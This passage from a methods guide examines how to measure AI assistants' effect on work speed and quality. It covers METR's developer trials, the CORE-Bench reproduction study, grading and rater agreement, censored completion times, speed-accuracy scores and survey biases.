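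After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. As when people drop out of a trial, the direction of the error depends on which tasks are missing. If developers gave up on the longest unaided tasks, the ones they finished were quicker than average, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

Coding agents also made time harder to measure. A developer can start an agent on one task, work on a second while waiting, then return to check the first. If both tasks are finished after an hour and the developer reports an hour for each, the study counts two hours of work when only one has passed, so work with AI looks slower than it was. Subtracting too much waiting time makes it look faster than it was.

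Comparing times can also mislead if developers did different work with AI. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The comparison understates AI's benefit if they did more with AI, and overstates it if they accepted worse code from it. Others said they had started taking on tasks that suited agents. AI might save ten hours on a feature that nobody would have written by hand, but that feature may not be worth ten hours of work.

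METR considers refusals and withheld tasks the most serious problems, and concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit. The argument about selection is convincing, but the true benefit could still be smaller than the estimates, because they also contain random error and the mistakes in reported time could go either way. METR thinks, mainly from conversations with participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it describes the experiment itself as only very weak evidence of how much more.

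### What METR proposed instead

METR listed six alternatives. One was to keep the design but run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that more people would accept unaided work and finish it. Another was to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the study would need many more participants to reach the same precision.

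A third option was to set the tasks in advance, so that developers could not choose which ones to submit. The remaining three options, which have no unaided condition, were to observe how people use AI in ordinary work, ask carefully designed survey questions, or test how well agents complete tasks on their own. In February 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng tried the observational approach by analysing 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by METR's own technical staff to put an upper limit on the productivity gain. Such records contain only work done with AI, so researchers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

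In METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

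Everyone had the same goal and could keep improving the program, so the researchers could compare progress at every point without waiting for people to finish. People who refuse to work by hand may also be willing to use an older model. But nobody worked unaided, so the study measures the advantage of one assistant over another. Its result can't be compared with the +19% or −4%, which compare AI with manual work. The study was also a pilot with a single task, and the newer model's advantage might be much larger or smaller on another task.

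### The CORE-Bench study

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind a scientific paper and obtain the published result. The best agents now score close to 100%, so Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent also saves people time on this kind of work (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026).

The researchers selected 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences and chose one result from each to reproduce. Five of the study's authors, all with a master's degree in data science, acted as evaluators. Each worked on ten papers, five by hand and five with the coding agent Codex running GPT-5.4, which gave 25 sessions in each condition. The researchers randomised the assignment and the order. In manual sessions, evaluators could search the web but not use generative AI or AI search summaries. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one by hand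 and at least one with the agent, so a difficult paper lengthened the times in both conditions.

Nadgir and colleagues estimate that manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent (an assisted-to-manual time ratio of 0.47). Five manual sessions and no assisted ones reached the three-hour limit, so the real difference is probably larger.

In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after the evaluator started it. The result therefore mostly compares a person with an agent working alone. It still measures the effect of having the assistant, but it shows little about how well people and agents work together when the agent cannot finish alone.

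A more serious weakness is that the evaluators also wrote the paper. They knew what the study was for, and an author who expects a speed-up may unintentionally work with less urgency by hand. The team published detailed session logs, which outsiders can check for obvious delays but not for a slightly slower pace. Such a bias could inflate the ratio, though it would have to be very large to double the time on its own. The researchers also acknowledge that five people with similar training are a narrow sample.

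The study measures speed but not accuracy, because the researchers had no verified answers apart from the results printed in the papers. They point out that working through code by hand can teach someone how a study was done. An evaluator who leaves everything to the agent may finish in half the time but learn much less about the paper.

### Fixed tasks or chosen tasks

METR's early trial found that AI made people slower, while the CORE-Bench study found it made them about twice as fast. These results do not contradict each other, because the tools were more than a generation apart. The tasks also differed. The developers in METR's trial chose work on code they had known for years. The evaluators in the CORE-Bench study received code other people had written, and had to install the right software and find the right script before they could run anything. They reported that the agent helped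 with this setup in all 25 sessions. Even with identical tools, AI would probably have saved more time in the CORE-Bench study.

The choice of tasks may also help explain why earlier programming experiments were so favourable to AI. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments with set tasks, in which developers finished 56% and 21% faster with AI. Developers in the first wrote a basic web server, a small, self-contained exercise that probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. They didn't need to know the history of a large project or satisfy its reviewers.

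Tasks that participants choose themselves are closer to real work, and participants bring the knowledge they would normally have. However, these tasks vary greatly in size, so researchers need either good forecasts of how long each will take or a lot of data. Researchers also cannot mark everyone's work against the same answer key, and they depend on participants to submit a fair selection of tasks, which becomes harder as people come to rely on AI.

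With fixed tasks, several people can do the same task in each condition, so researchers can separate the task's difficulty from the effect of the assistant. Participants cannot withhold the tasks on which AI would help most, though they can still refuse to join. Researchers can also reuse a task later to compare newer models, if it has not become too easy or entered their training data. However, the result depends largely on which tasks the researchers choose, as the Boston Consulting Group experiment showed with one task that suited GPT-4 and another designed so that it would fail.

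In some workplaces, researchers could avoid part of this trade-off by drawing tasks at random from an existing queue, such as a month of customer requests. The tasks would be real, but neither the researchers nor the participants would have picked them. Participants should then commit to a task order before they learn which tasks allow AI, and the researchers should report every task that someone started or refused, including unfinished ones.

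## Measuring accuracy and completion time

Researchers have to decide what counts as a correct answer and which minutes to include in the completion time. These decisions can change the size of an assistant's measured effect, and occasionally its direction.

### Answer keys and partial credit

For questions with one right answer, researchers can write an answer key before anyone takes part. The key needs checking, because an assistant that is right where the key is wrong will lower people's scores. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) asked three financial analysts to find facts about large banks in public documents, with and without a chatbot that searched those documents. The key was a set of answers that another team had already found by hand and reviewed several times. Botti and colleagues report "agreement"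 with the key, because nobody knows the true answers for certain.

A member of the earlier team rated each answer as an exact match, substantially similar, unclear or incorrect. The researchers counted the first two ratings as correct and excluded the 20 unclear answers. Counting only exact matches as correct gave broadly similar results.

A computer can mark some kinds of work. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, the researchers tested models without users by running each repaired query and checking whether it returned the same rows as a reference query. This is fast and impartial, but a faulty query can return the right rows from one database and the wrong ones from another.

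Giving partial credit can change which group scores higher. Suppose a complete answer contains four facts. Half of the people working alone find all four and the other half find none, while everyone with the assistant finds three. With one point per fact, the average score is 50% without the assistant and 75% with it. If only complete answers count, the scores are 50% and zero. Researchers should choose the scoring rule before they see the results, based on how useful an incomplete answer would be to the person who needs it. A reading list with one book missing is still useful, but a list of a patient's allergies with one missing may be dangerous.

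Studies should count blanks and wrong answers separately, because an assistant can lead participants to give a wrong answer instead of "I don't know", as apparently happened on one Maastricht scenario.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Suppose an assistant corrects half of the answers people would otherwise get wrong. If people working alone get 50% right, accuracy rises to 75%, and a study needs about 55 independent answers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they get 96% right, accuracy rises only to 98%, and the study needs more than 1,100 answers in each condition.

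Very hard tasks can also hide a benefit. If a task has five difficult steps and the assistant helps with one, people may get further but still fail. In the biology trial, so few people in either group completed the core tasks that the completion rates revealed little.

A small gain on hard questions may also mean that the assistant does poorly on them. When the analysts could use the chatbot and check its answers, their agreement with the answer key rose from 67% to 90% on easy questions, but only from 35% to 41% on the hardest ones. When they had to accept the chatbot's first reply, they got just 33% of the hardest questions right, so the chatbot's errors probably limited the gain.

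*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using a pilot to check whether the tasks are too easy or too hard. If pilot participants working without the assistant get about half the answers right, accuracy has room to rise or fall measurably when others use it.

### Rubrics and blind grading

An essay or a business plan has no single right answer, so graders score it with a rubric, a list of qualities with a description of what earns each score. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), an essay scored 5 for accuracy if all its points were accurate, 4 if most were, and 3 if accurate and inaccurate information were equally common. Under this rule, an essay with three accurate points scores higher than one with twenty points and a single mistake, so the rubric also scored depth and breadth separately.

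Graders should not know who had the assistant. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend using graders with no other role in the study, removing identifying information, and shuffling the order of the work.

Evidence from medical trials suggests that blinding matters most when assessors must use judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that, for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, odds ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.64 times those from blinded ones (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a treatment halved the odds of a bad outcome (a ratio of 0.5), unblinded assessors would typically report a ratio of 0.32. In analyses that combined subjective and objective outcomes, the average bias was negligible. Blind grading is therefore important for essays but adds little for multiple-choice tests.

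Removing names may not hide which condition a piece came from, because graders may recognise AI-written text by its style. Researchers can ask graders to guess the condition for each piece, then report how often the guesses were right.

### Agreement between graders

Two graders can agree often just by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

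Suppose two graders each mark 90 of 100 answers as right, and they agree on 86. If they marked at random at those rates, they would agree on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22, which is poor despite the 86% agreement.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders. The *Principles and Guidelines* suggest a minimum of about 0.70. Averaging several graders' scores raises reliability. If one grader's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.5/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 0.75.

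In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, two experts scored each essay independently, then discussed and resolved their differences. Discussion can catch mistakes, but researchers should calculate agreement from the scores given before it, since one confident grader may have persuaded the other.

Graders can agree closely and still give incorrect scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), three or four graders with postgraduate degrees scored each essay without knowing its condition. The researchers told them that scoring similarly to the other graders would improve their chances of winning a bonus. This encourages consistency, but it also rewards graders for guessing what will impress the others. If polished prose impresses them all, they can all overrate the content.

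### How fluent text raises scores

In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, AI made consultants less likely to recommend the right brand but raised the coherence scores they received from graders, who did not know the correct answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* also compares coherence scores among only the consultants who recommended the wrong brand. In that group, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher. Researchers using only this rubric would have concluded that AI improved the work.

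Comparing only the wrong answers is not entirely fair, because some consultants who answered wrongly with AI would probably have been right without it, and they may have been better writers to begin with. But coherence was also higher with AI across the whole randomised groups, a comparison this problem does not affect.

On the shoe task, the researchers found that adjusting for spelling and grammar errors hardly changed the results, so fewer errors don't explain the higher quality scores. Graders may still have responded to length, layout or a confident tone.

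Graders can score content and style separately, and it helps to give them a list of the facts or arguments a good answer needs. Polished writing is more likely to inflate an overall rating. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* collected separate scores for content and style and let graders look up factual claims, but it used the overall rating as its main measure of essay quality.

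### Using AI to grade

An AI grader can score thousands of answers cheaply, but researchers need to compare its scores with human ones. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave separate scores for parts of the content and the writing, and ordinary code added them up. The researchers repeated the grading to check whether the scores were stable, and scored a random sample by hand.

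*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) removed the formatting from essays before an LLM scored them, so that headings and bullet points could not affect the scores. People also rated 107 of the essays. The LLM's scores differed less between conditions than the human ratings did, so the LLM did not seem to exaggerate the effect.

The choice of grader can reverse a result. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants wrote captions after learning that either a person or ChatGPT would evaluate their captions. ChatGPT and three people then graded every caption. ChatGPT gave higher average scores to participants who expected a human evaluator, while the human graders gave higher average scores to those who expected ChatGPT. Two of the three people accounted for the human result, so a different panel might have produced the same result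 as ChatGPT.

Percentage gains on a rating scale can also mislead, so it is better to report gains in points. Human graders and GPT-4 both scored the consultants' shoe task, and GPT-4 was far more generous, giving consultants without AI an average of 7.1 compared with the human graders' 4.4. The gains for consultants with AI and prompt training were similar, at 1.3 points under GPT-4's grading and 1.5 under the human graders', but as percentages of the unaided averages they were 19% and 34%.

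### Which minutes to count

The clock should normally start when participants first see the task and stop when they submit a final answer. Completion time then includes reading, writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. A clock that starts with the first prompt leaves out the time spent deciding what to ask.

In *NeuDiff Agent*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the time from receiving neutron measurements to producing a crystal structure that passed a standard publication check. The process took 435 minutes manually and an average of about 87 or 94 minutes with an AI agent, depending on the underlying model. The comparison used only one dataset and one manual run. The agent runs followed a fixed list of prompts, so their times do not include working out what to ask.

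Xiao and colleagues separated user time from machine time, which is essential when an agent works in the background. Elapsed time runs from the start of the task to the finish. Active human time is the part a person spends working on the task, and waiting time is the part when they can't work on it until the agent finishes.

Suppose an office worker has two reports to write, each of which would take an hour by hand, and gives them to two agents:

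| Report | Instructing the agent | Agent working | Checking | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00–9:10 | 9:10–9:50 | 9:50–10:00 | 60 minutes |
| B | 9:10–9:20 | 9:20–10:00 | 10:00–10:10 | 60 minutes |

With the agents, both reports are ready after 70 minutes instead of 120, and the worker is busy for only 40 of those minutes, even though the elapsed time for each report is no shorter.

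A client waiting for one report cares about elapsed time, while an employer cares about active time plus any waiting time the worker cannot use for something else. When people run several agents at once, as many developers in METR's late-2025 experiment did, researchers should time the whole batch or count overlapping minutes only once.

In its analysis of Claude Code sessions, METR (2026) estimated active time by counting every ten-minute window in which a staff member typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if several sessions were active in it, to avoid double counting. The estimate is imprecise. Someone who types a message at 9:02 and another at 9:31 is credited with 20 minutes, whether they spent two minutes on the task or read the agent's output for half an hour.

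### Ratios and log times

A few slow tasks can dominate an average. Suppose three tasks take these times:

| Task | By hand | With the assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.50 |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 23.3 minutes | 18.3 minutes | 0.79 |
| Geometric mean | 20.0 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 0.63 |

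The arithmetic mean adds the times and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. The geometric mean of the assisted times is the cube root of 5 × 10 × 40, or 12.6.

All three tasks together take 55 minutes with the assistant instead of 70, a ratio of 0.79. Someone who wants to know how many hours the assistant will save needs this ratio. The geometric ratio of 0.63 describes the typical proportional change and counts each task equally, however long it is. A regression on log times, such as the one in METR's first trial, estimates the geometric ratio.

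Researchers should average the ratios of assisted to unaided time with a geometric mean, because the result of an arithmetic mean depends on which time is the denominator. If an assistant halves the time on one task and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests a slowdown. Dividing unaided time by assisted time also gives 1.25, which then suggests that the assistant makes people faster. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

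If participants take half as long with AI, studies may report a time ratio of 0.5, a 50% time saving, or a doubling of speed. METR's "time savings factor" is time without AI divided by time with it, so here it would be 2.

### Tasks that people do not finish

If someone is still working when a 20-minute limit expires, the researchers know only that the task would have taken longer than 20 minutes. Such a time is called censored. Leaving out censored times removes the slowest attempts, while recording them as exactly 20 minutes makes them too short. Either mistake usually favours the condition in which more people ran out of time. In the CORE-Bench study, five manual sessions reached the limit and were recorded as ending there, so their times were too short.

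Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses the partial information in censored times. Suppose five people start a task with a 20-minute limit. Three finish after 8, 12 and 15 minutes, one leaves for a meeting after 10, and one is still working at 20. The average among those who finish is 11.7 minutes, which is too low for the whole group because the other two would have needed more than 10 and more than 20 minutes.

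The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of people who would still be working at each point. Whenever someone finishes, it multiplies the previous share by the fraction of those still working who did not finish at that moment:

| Time | Still working just before | Estimated share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 12 minutes | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

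The estimated median is 15 minutes, the first time at which the share drops below half. The person who left for a meeting counts until minute 10 and then drops out of the calculation. This assumes they would have gone on to finish at the same rate as the others.

That assumption is reasonable for someone who left for a meeting, but not for someone who gave up because the task was too hard. If the person who left at minute 10 had given up, it would be better to treat the task as unfinished for the full 20 minutes, which would make the share unfinished at the end 40% instead of 27%.

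Researchers can estimate a time ratio with an accelerated failure time model. It resembles a regression on log times, but for each censored task it uses the probability that the time exceeds the limit.

### The SQL debugging study

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, 16 people each tried to repair up to four faulty database queries, with 20 minutes for each. They had web search alone for one query and search plus ChatGPT for the other three. The researchers varied the order and made sure that each query served equally often as the one without ChatGPT. These are the results for every attempt:

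| Outcome | Search only | Search plus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 1 | 23 |
| Completed incorrectly | 4 | 9 |
| Ran out of time | 6 | 8 |
| Gave up | 5 | 3 |
| Total attempts | 16 | 43 |

Among completed tasks, 20% were correct with search alone (1 of 5) and 72% with ChatGPT (23 of 32). Among all attempts, 6% were correct with search alone (1 of 16) and 53% with ChatGPT (23 of 43). ChatGPT looks helpful on both measures, but only the second shows how often people who try to fix a broken query succeed.

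Comparing only completed tasks could badly distort the times. If completed tasks took an average of 12 minutes in both conditions, ChatGPT would seem to save no time, even though 11 of the 16 search-only attempts were unfinished, compared with 11 of 43 with ChatGPT. The five completed search-only tasks probably came from stronger participants or easier queries, so they are a poor comparison for the 32 completed with ChatGPT. If every abandoned attempt counts as unfinished, the median time is over 20 minutes with search alone and under 20 with ChatGPT.

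Five of the 48 planned attempts with ChatGPT did not take place because sessions ran out of time, and the participants who missed them may have been slower. Even if all five had failed, 48% of attempts with ChatGPT would have been correct. The researchers call the comparison exploratory because each person had only one search-only task, leaving 16 attempts for comparison. The difference is large enough that ChatGPT probably helped, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

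### When speed and accuracy pull in different directions

People can usually work faster if they accept more mistakes. If an assistant makes them quicker but less accurate, they may be checking less.

A study can fix the time and measure the work. On the Boston Consulting Group's shoe task, nobody could finish early, and the last question asked for the outline of a long article so that even fast consultants had something to do. A study can also fix the standard and measure the time, as Xiao and colleagues did by requiring a structure that passed the publication check. This measures the time to a correct answer, but participants must be able to find out that an answer is wrong and try again. Without that feedback, a wrong answer after five minutes does not show how long a right one would have taken.

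When participants control their own pace and get no feedback, researchers should report both accuracy and time. Some combine them in an inverse efficiency score:

inverse efficiency score = average time on correct answers / proportion correct

Lower scores are better. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* gives the example of someone who takes 900 milliseconds and gets 90% right, for a score of 1,000.

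*Telephone Games* (Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk, 2026) traced the score to a 1983 book that used the formula only to illustrate a theoretical point. Later researchers apparently misread this as a recommendation. In simulations where people traded accuracy for speed without any change in ability, the score still differed between conditions. It also depends mostly on time. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found the same in real data.

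Suppose office workers take 10 minutes and get 90% right by hand, and take 5 minutes and get 60% right with an assistant. If their score is completion time divided by the proportion correct, where lower is better, it improves from 11.1 to 8.3 even though they make four times as many mistakes.

Liesefeld and colleagues prefer the Balanced Integration Score. It expresses accuracy and time as standard deviations above or below the average across all participants and conditions, then subtracts time from accuracy. In their simulations, this removed most of the false difference. But they simulated quick choices between two options. The score also gives equal weight to a standard deviation of accuracy and a standard deviation of time, however serious a mistake would be in practice.

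For office work, it is more useful to estimate how long it takes to find and fix a mistake. In the example, the assistant saves 5 minutes but adds 0.3 mistakes per task, so it is worth using only if finding and fixing a mistake takes less than 5/0.3, or about 17 minutes.

### The financial analysts

The study by Botti and colleagues measured both accuracy and completion time. The analysts answered questions about nine European banks in three ways. When working by hand, they could search for words in the documents but could not use the web or AI. In the "naive" condition, they had to accept the chatbot's first reply. In the "interactive" condition, they could ask follow-up questions or check the documents. The chatbot used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

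| Condition | Average time per question | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.0 minutes | 52.9% |
| Naive use | 0.3 minutes | 58.9% |
| Interactive use | 1.2 minutes | 65.9% |

The average of 0.3 minutes cannot be right, because the analysts noted their start and end times to the nearest minute and the researchers recorded anything under a minute as half a minute. No average can therefore be below 0.5. The three analysts averaged 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 minutes. An overall average of about 0.6 would make naive use nearly seven times as fast as manual work, not "up to a factor of 10" as stated in the abstract. Timing to the nearest minute is too coarse for a task that takes seconds, though it is adequate for one that takes four minutes.

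The researchers also modelled average times, adjusting for the analyst and the difficulty of the question. The coefficients imply time ratios of 0.19 for naive use and 0.38 for interactive use, so the savings are still large.

The accuracy results need more caution. A computer randomly assigned questions to manual work or naive use, but the gain in agreement from naive use was not statistically significant. The gain with interactive use was significant (p = 0.014), but this condition always came last. The analysts returned to the questions from the naive condition after at least two weeks, so they may have remembered some or improved at the task.

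The averages also conceal a trade-off for one of the analysts:

| Analyst | By hand | Interactive use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 minutes, 48.6% | 1.0 minute, 60.3% |
| B | 3.9 minutes, 33.3% | 1.8 minutes, 75.0% |
| C | 1.9 minutes, 72.9% | 1.2 minutes, 66.7% |

Analysts A and B became faster and more accurate. Analyst C, who knew the most about banking and the least about AI, saved 0.7 minutes per question but agreed with the answer key less often, by 6.2 percentage points. If that fall is real and the key is right, the chatbot saves C time overall only where finding and fixing a mistake takes less than about 11 minutes (0.7/0.062). But C answered only about 50 questions in each condition, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

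## Asking participants whether the assistant helped

Most studies also include a questionnaire, because timers and answer keys don't measure how hard the work felt or whether people want to keep the assistant. Participants are the best source on their own effort and preferences. They are much worse at judging how much time the assistant saved, because they have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

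### Three standard questionnaires

Fred Davis's scale of perceived usefulness, published in 1989, has six statements, such as that using the system would help people finish tasks more quickly or make their job easier. People rate each one on seven points from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", and researchers usually average the answers. The score measures how strongly people believe the system is useful, which they can believe before they have used it and even while it slows them down.

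The System Usability Scale (SUS) measures how easy people find a system to use. People rate ten statements, half positive and half negative (such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex"), from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers subtract 1 from each answer to a positive statement, subtract each answer to a negative statement from 5, then add up the results and multiply by 2.5. Someone who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gets 10 × 3 × 2.5, or 75 out of 100. By a common rule of thumb, scores from 70 to 85 are good and higher ones excellent. But a chatbot that gives wrong answers through a simple interface can still score well. The SUS also rarely suits the manual condition, where participants usually have no system to rate.

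The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task felt. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Participants can fill it in after working unaided and again after working with the assistant, which makes it the most useful of these questionnaires for comparing the two conditions.

Researchers score the workload questionnaire in different ways. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, reported scores from 0 to 100. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, added up six ratings from 1 to 20. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, averaged five ratings from 1 to 7, leaving out physical demand and reversing the rating for success. Under this last method, suppose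 a participant gives 3 for mental demand, 2 for feeling rushed, 6 for success, 3 for hard work and 1 for frustration. The 6 becomes 8 − 6 = 2, and the average is 2.2. A score of 36 would be fairly low on either of the first two scales and impossible on the third, so papers need to state how they scored the questionnaire.

### Why a single home-made rating is weak

Many researchers write one question of their own, such as "How helpful was the assistant?" on a scale from 1 to 5. One participant may answer 4 because the assistant was quick and another because it was pleasant to use, and the researchers can't tell the reason from the score. The wording also implies that the assistant helped.

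Random errors, such as misreading a question, matter more when participants answer only one question. If each question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of six has a reliability of 6 × 0.5/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or 0.86, by the formula used earlier for averaging graders. But averaging does not remove an error that all the questions share. For example, people who overrate AI in general will probably do so on all six of Davis's statements.

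The wording of the question can also change the answer a great deal. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. Three differently worded questions about how much more valuable their work was with AI produced median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. The median answer for how much faster they were was 3 times. METR had expected the speed answers to be higher, because people use AI for quick extra tasks that add little value. But two of the value questions also produced different numbers, when they were supposed to produce roughly the same one.

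### Forecast, memory and measurement

In METR's first trial, the developers' task forecasts showed how much time they expected AI to save. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their times overall. Becker and colleagues also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and offered them up to $50 for an accurate answer. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these are the implied times with it:

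| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24% and later estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Although they had reported their own working times, they still had to guess how long the AI tasks would have taken by hand.

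The evidence that developers misjudged the assistant's effect is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, the lower end of the confidence interval, the developers' later estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable. METR (2025) therefore considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust message than "AI slows down developers".

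But researchers can't correct other surveys by subtracting the same 39 points. The error may be smaller with newer tools that do save time, or when people know about the earlier result. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. METR weakly favors the view that its staff were more realistic, but the staff may have overcorrected or had work that suited AI less.

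### Predicted and measured savings on short tasks

Yu and colleagues studied much smaller tasks, with 2,691 participants across three experiments. They wrote 24 tasks that people could finish in under five minutes without help. The tasks came in pairs, with an easier and a harder version of each, such as naming one Olympic medallist and naming five. The assistant was GPT-4o, in a chat window below the answer box.

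In the second experiment, 600 people read the tasks and predicted how much time and effort they would take. The researchers randomly assigned a second sample of 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot. Those with the chatbot had to prompt it at least once per task. The researchers used separate samples because people who had already studied a task might do it faster, although 307 people ended up in both. They measured effort as the average NASA-TLX rating, from 1 to 7.

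| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People predicted their unaided time well but expected to finish with AI in half the time they actually took. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. On the easier versions, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it. Using AI did save effort, but less than people had predicted.

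AI saved the most time on writing a five-sentence product review (89 seconds) and rewriting a long, clumsy text (81 seconds). It also saved time on finding five other words for "enjoy", adding seven numbers and summarising articles. It slowed people down on five tasks, including naming the colour made by mixing black and white (by 35 seconds) and naming one Olympic medallist (by 31 seconds). AI reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks, so it made many of them easier without making them faster.

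Participants spent 48.7 of the 86.2 seconds writing the prompt, even though they copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions. A faster model would not shorten the writing time. But outside an experiment, people don't have to use a chatbot for simple questions such as what grey is made of, and those who use AI only where it saves time would do better than this average.

In practice, people don't choose that well. In the first experiment, 498 participants could choose whether to use AI, and they used it on 47% of tasks, while the prediction sample said they would use it on 33%. Those who worked alone reported slightly less effort than those who used AI (1.99 against 2.11). Yu and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI saved no effort, but people probably turned to AI when they found a task hard. The second experiment is the fairer test because it used random assignment, and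 in it AI reduced effort.

### Why less effort may feel like less time

People who use an assistant to do the thinking are left with easier work, such as pasting in a question and waiting. If they judge time partly by how hard they worked, those minutes will seem shorter than they were. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which pleasantness and mental load affected people's sense of time. In their own data, two of the five NASA-TLX questions, on mental demand and hard work, account for almost two thirds of the effort saved.

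Easier work may seem shorter, which could explain why METR's developers still believed the assistant was saving them time after weeks of work, but neither study tested this directly. Researchers could test it by asking for a time estimate after every task, then checking whether tasks that felt easier seemed shorter than others that took equally long. This also doesn't fully explain the results for the short tasks, where people made their predictions without doing the work. They may have forgotten that writing prompts and reading replies takes time.

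Using the assistant did not correct the error. In the third experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely to agree that working alone was faster on the easy tasks that followed. They also chose AI for 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had started alone. So a rating given after the session is not necessarily more accurate than a forecast.

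Less effort is a benefit even when the task takes longer. Someone might reasonably prefer 119 easy minutes to 100 exhausting ones, but researchers should report this benefit as a saving in effort, not time.

### What participants think the researchers want

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes demand characteristics, the cues in a study that participants use to work out what the researchers hope to find. It opens with a remark from 1908 about participants' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". Some people try to confirm the hypothesis, and a few try to disprove it.

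Participants in a fixed-order study can easily notice cues about the answer the researchers expect, because the researchers introduce an assistant halfway through and then ask how useful it was.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!"*, measured how strongly such cues affect stated preferences. In Bangalore, they showed 200 people the same video on two identical phones, and the interviewer said that one phone used "my new player". The interviewer's phone was preferred by 103 people and the other by 41, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, while 56 saw no difference. The ratio was 5 to 1 when a foreign interviewer with a translator questioned rickshaw drivers.

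The researchers then made one video visibly worse. When the interviewer claimed neither video player as her own, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse video, but this rose to 27 of 50 when the foreign interviewer said it was hers. The increase was smaller among university students, from 1 of 50 to 10 of 50. A lecturer who asks students to rate the lecturer's own chatbot has a similar problem, which may be worse if the lecturer also marks their work.

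An expectancy effect can occur even when participants have no wish to please the researchers. People who believe that AI works may notice its successes more than its failures, or approach the task with more confidence. Drug trials deal with this by giving the control group a placebo, but people can tell whether they are talking to a chatbot. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers can hide the condition from graders, but that this only partly solves the problem. Researchers also have to decide whether to treat the effect of expectations as an error. Employees who are given the same tool at work will have much the same beliefs, so the effect belongs in an estimate of what the rollout will do, but not in an estimate of what the model itself contributes.

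### The same assistant with different descriptions

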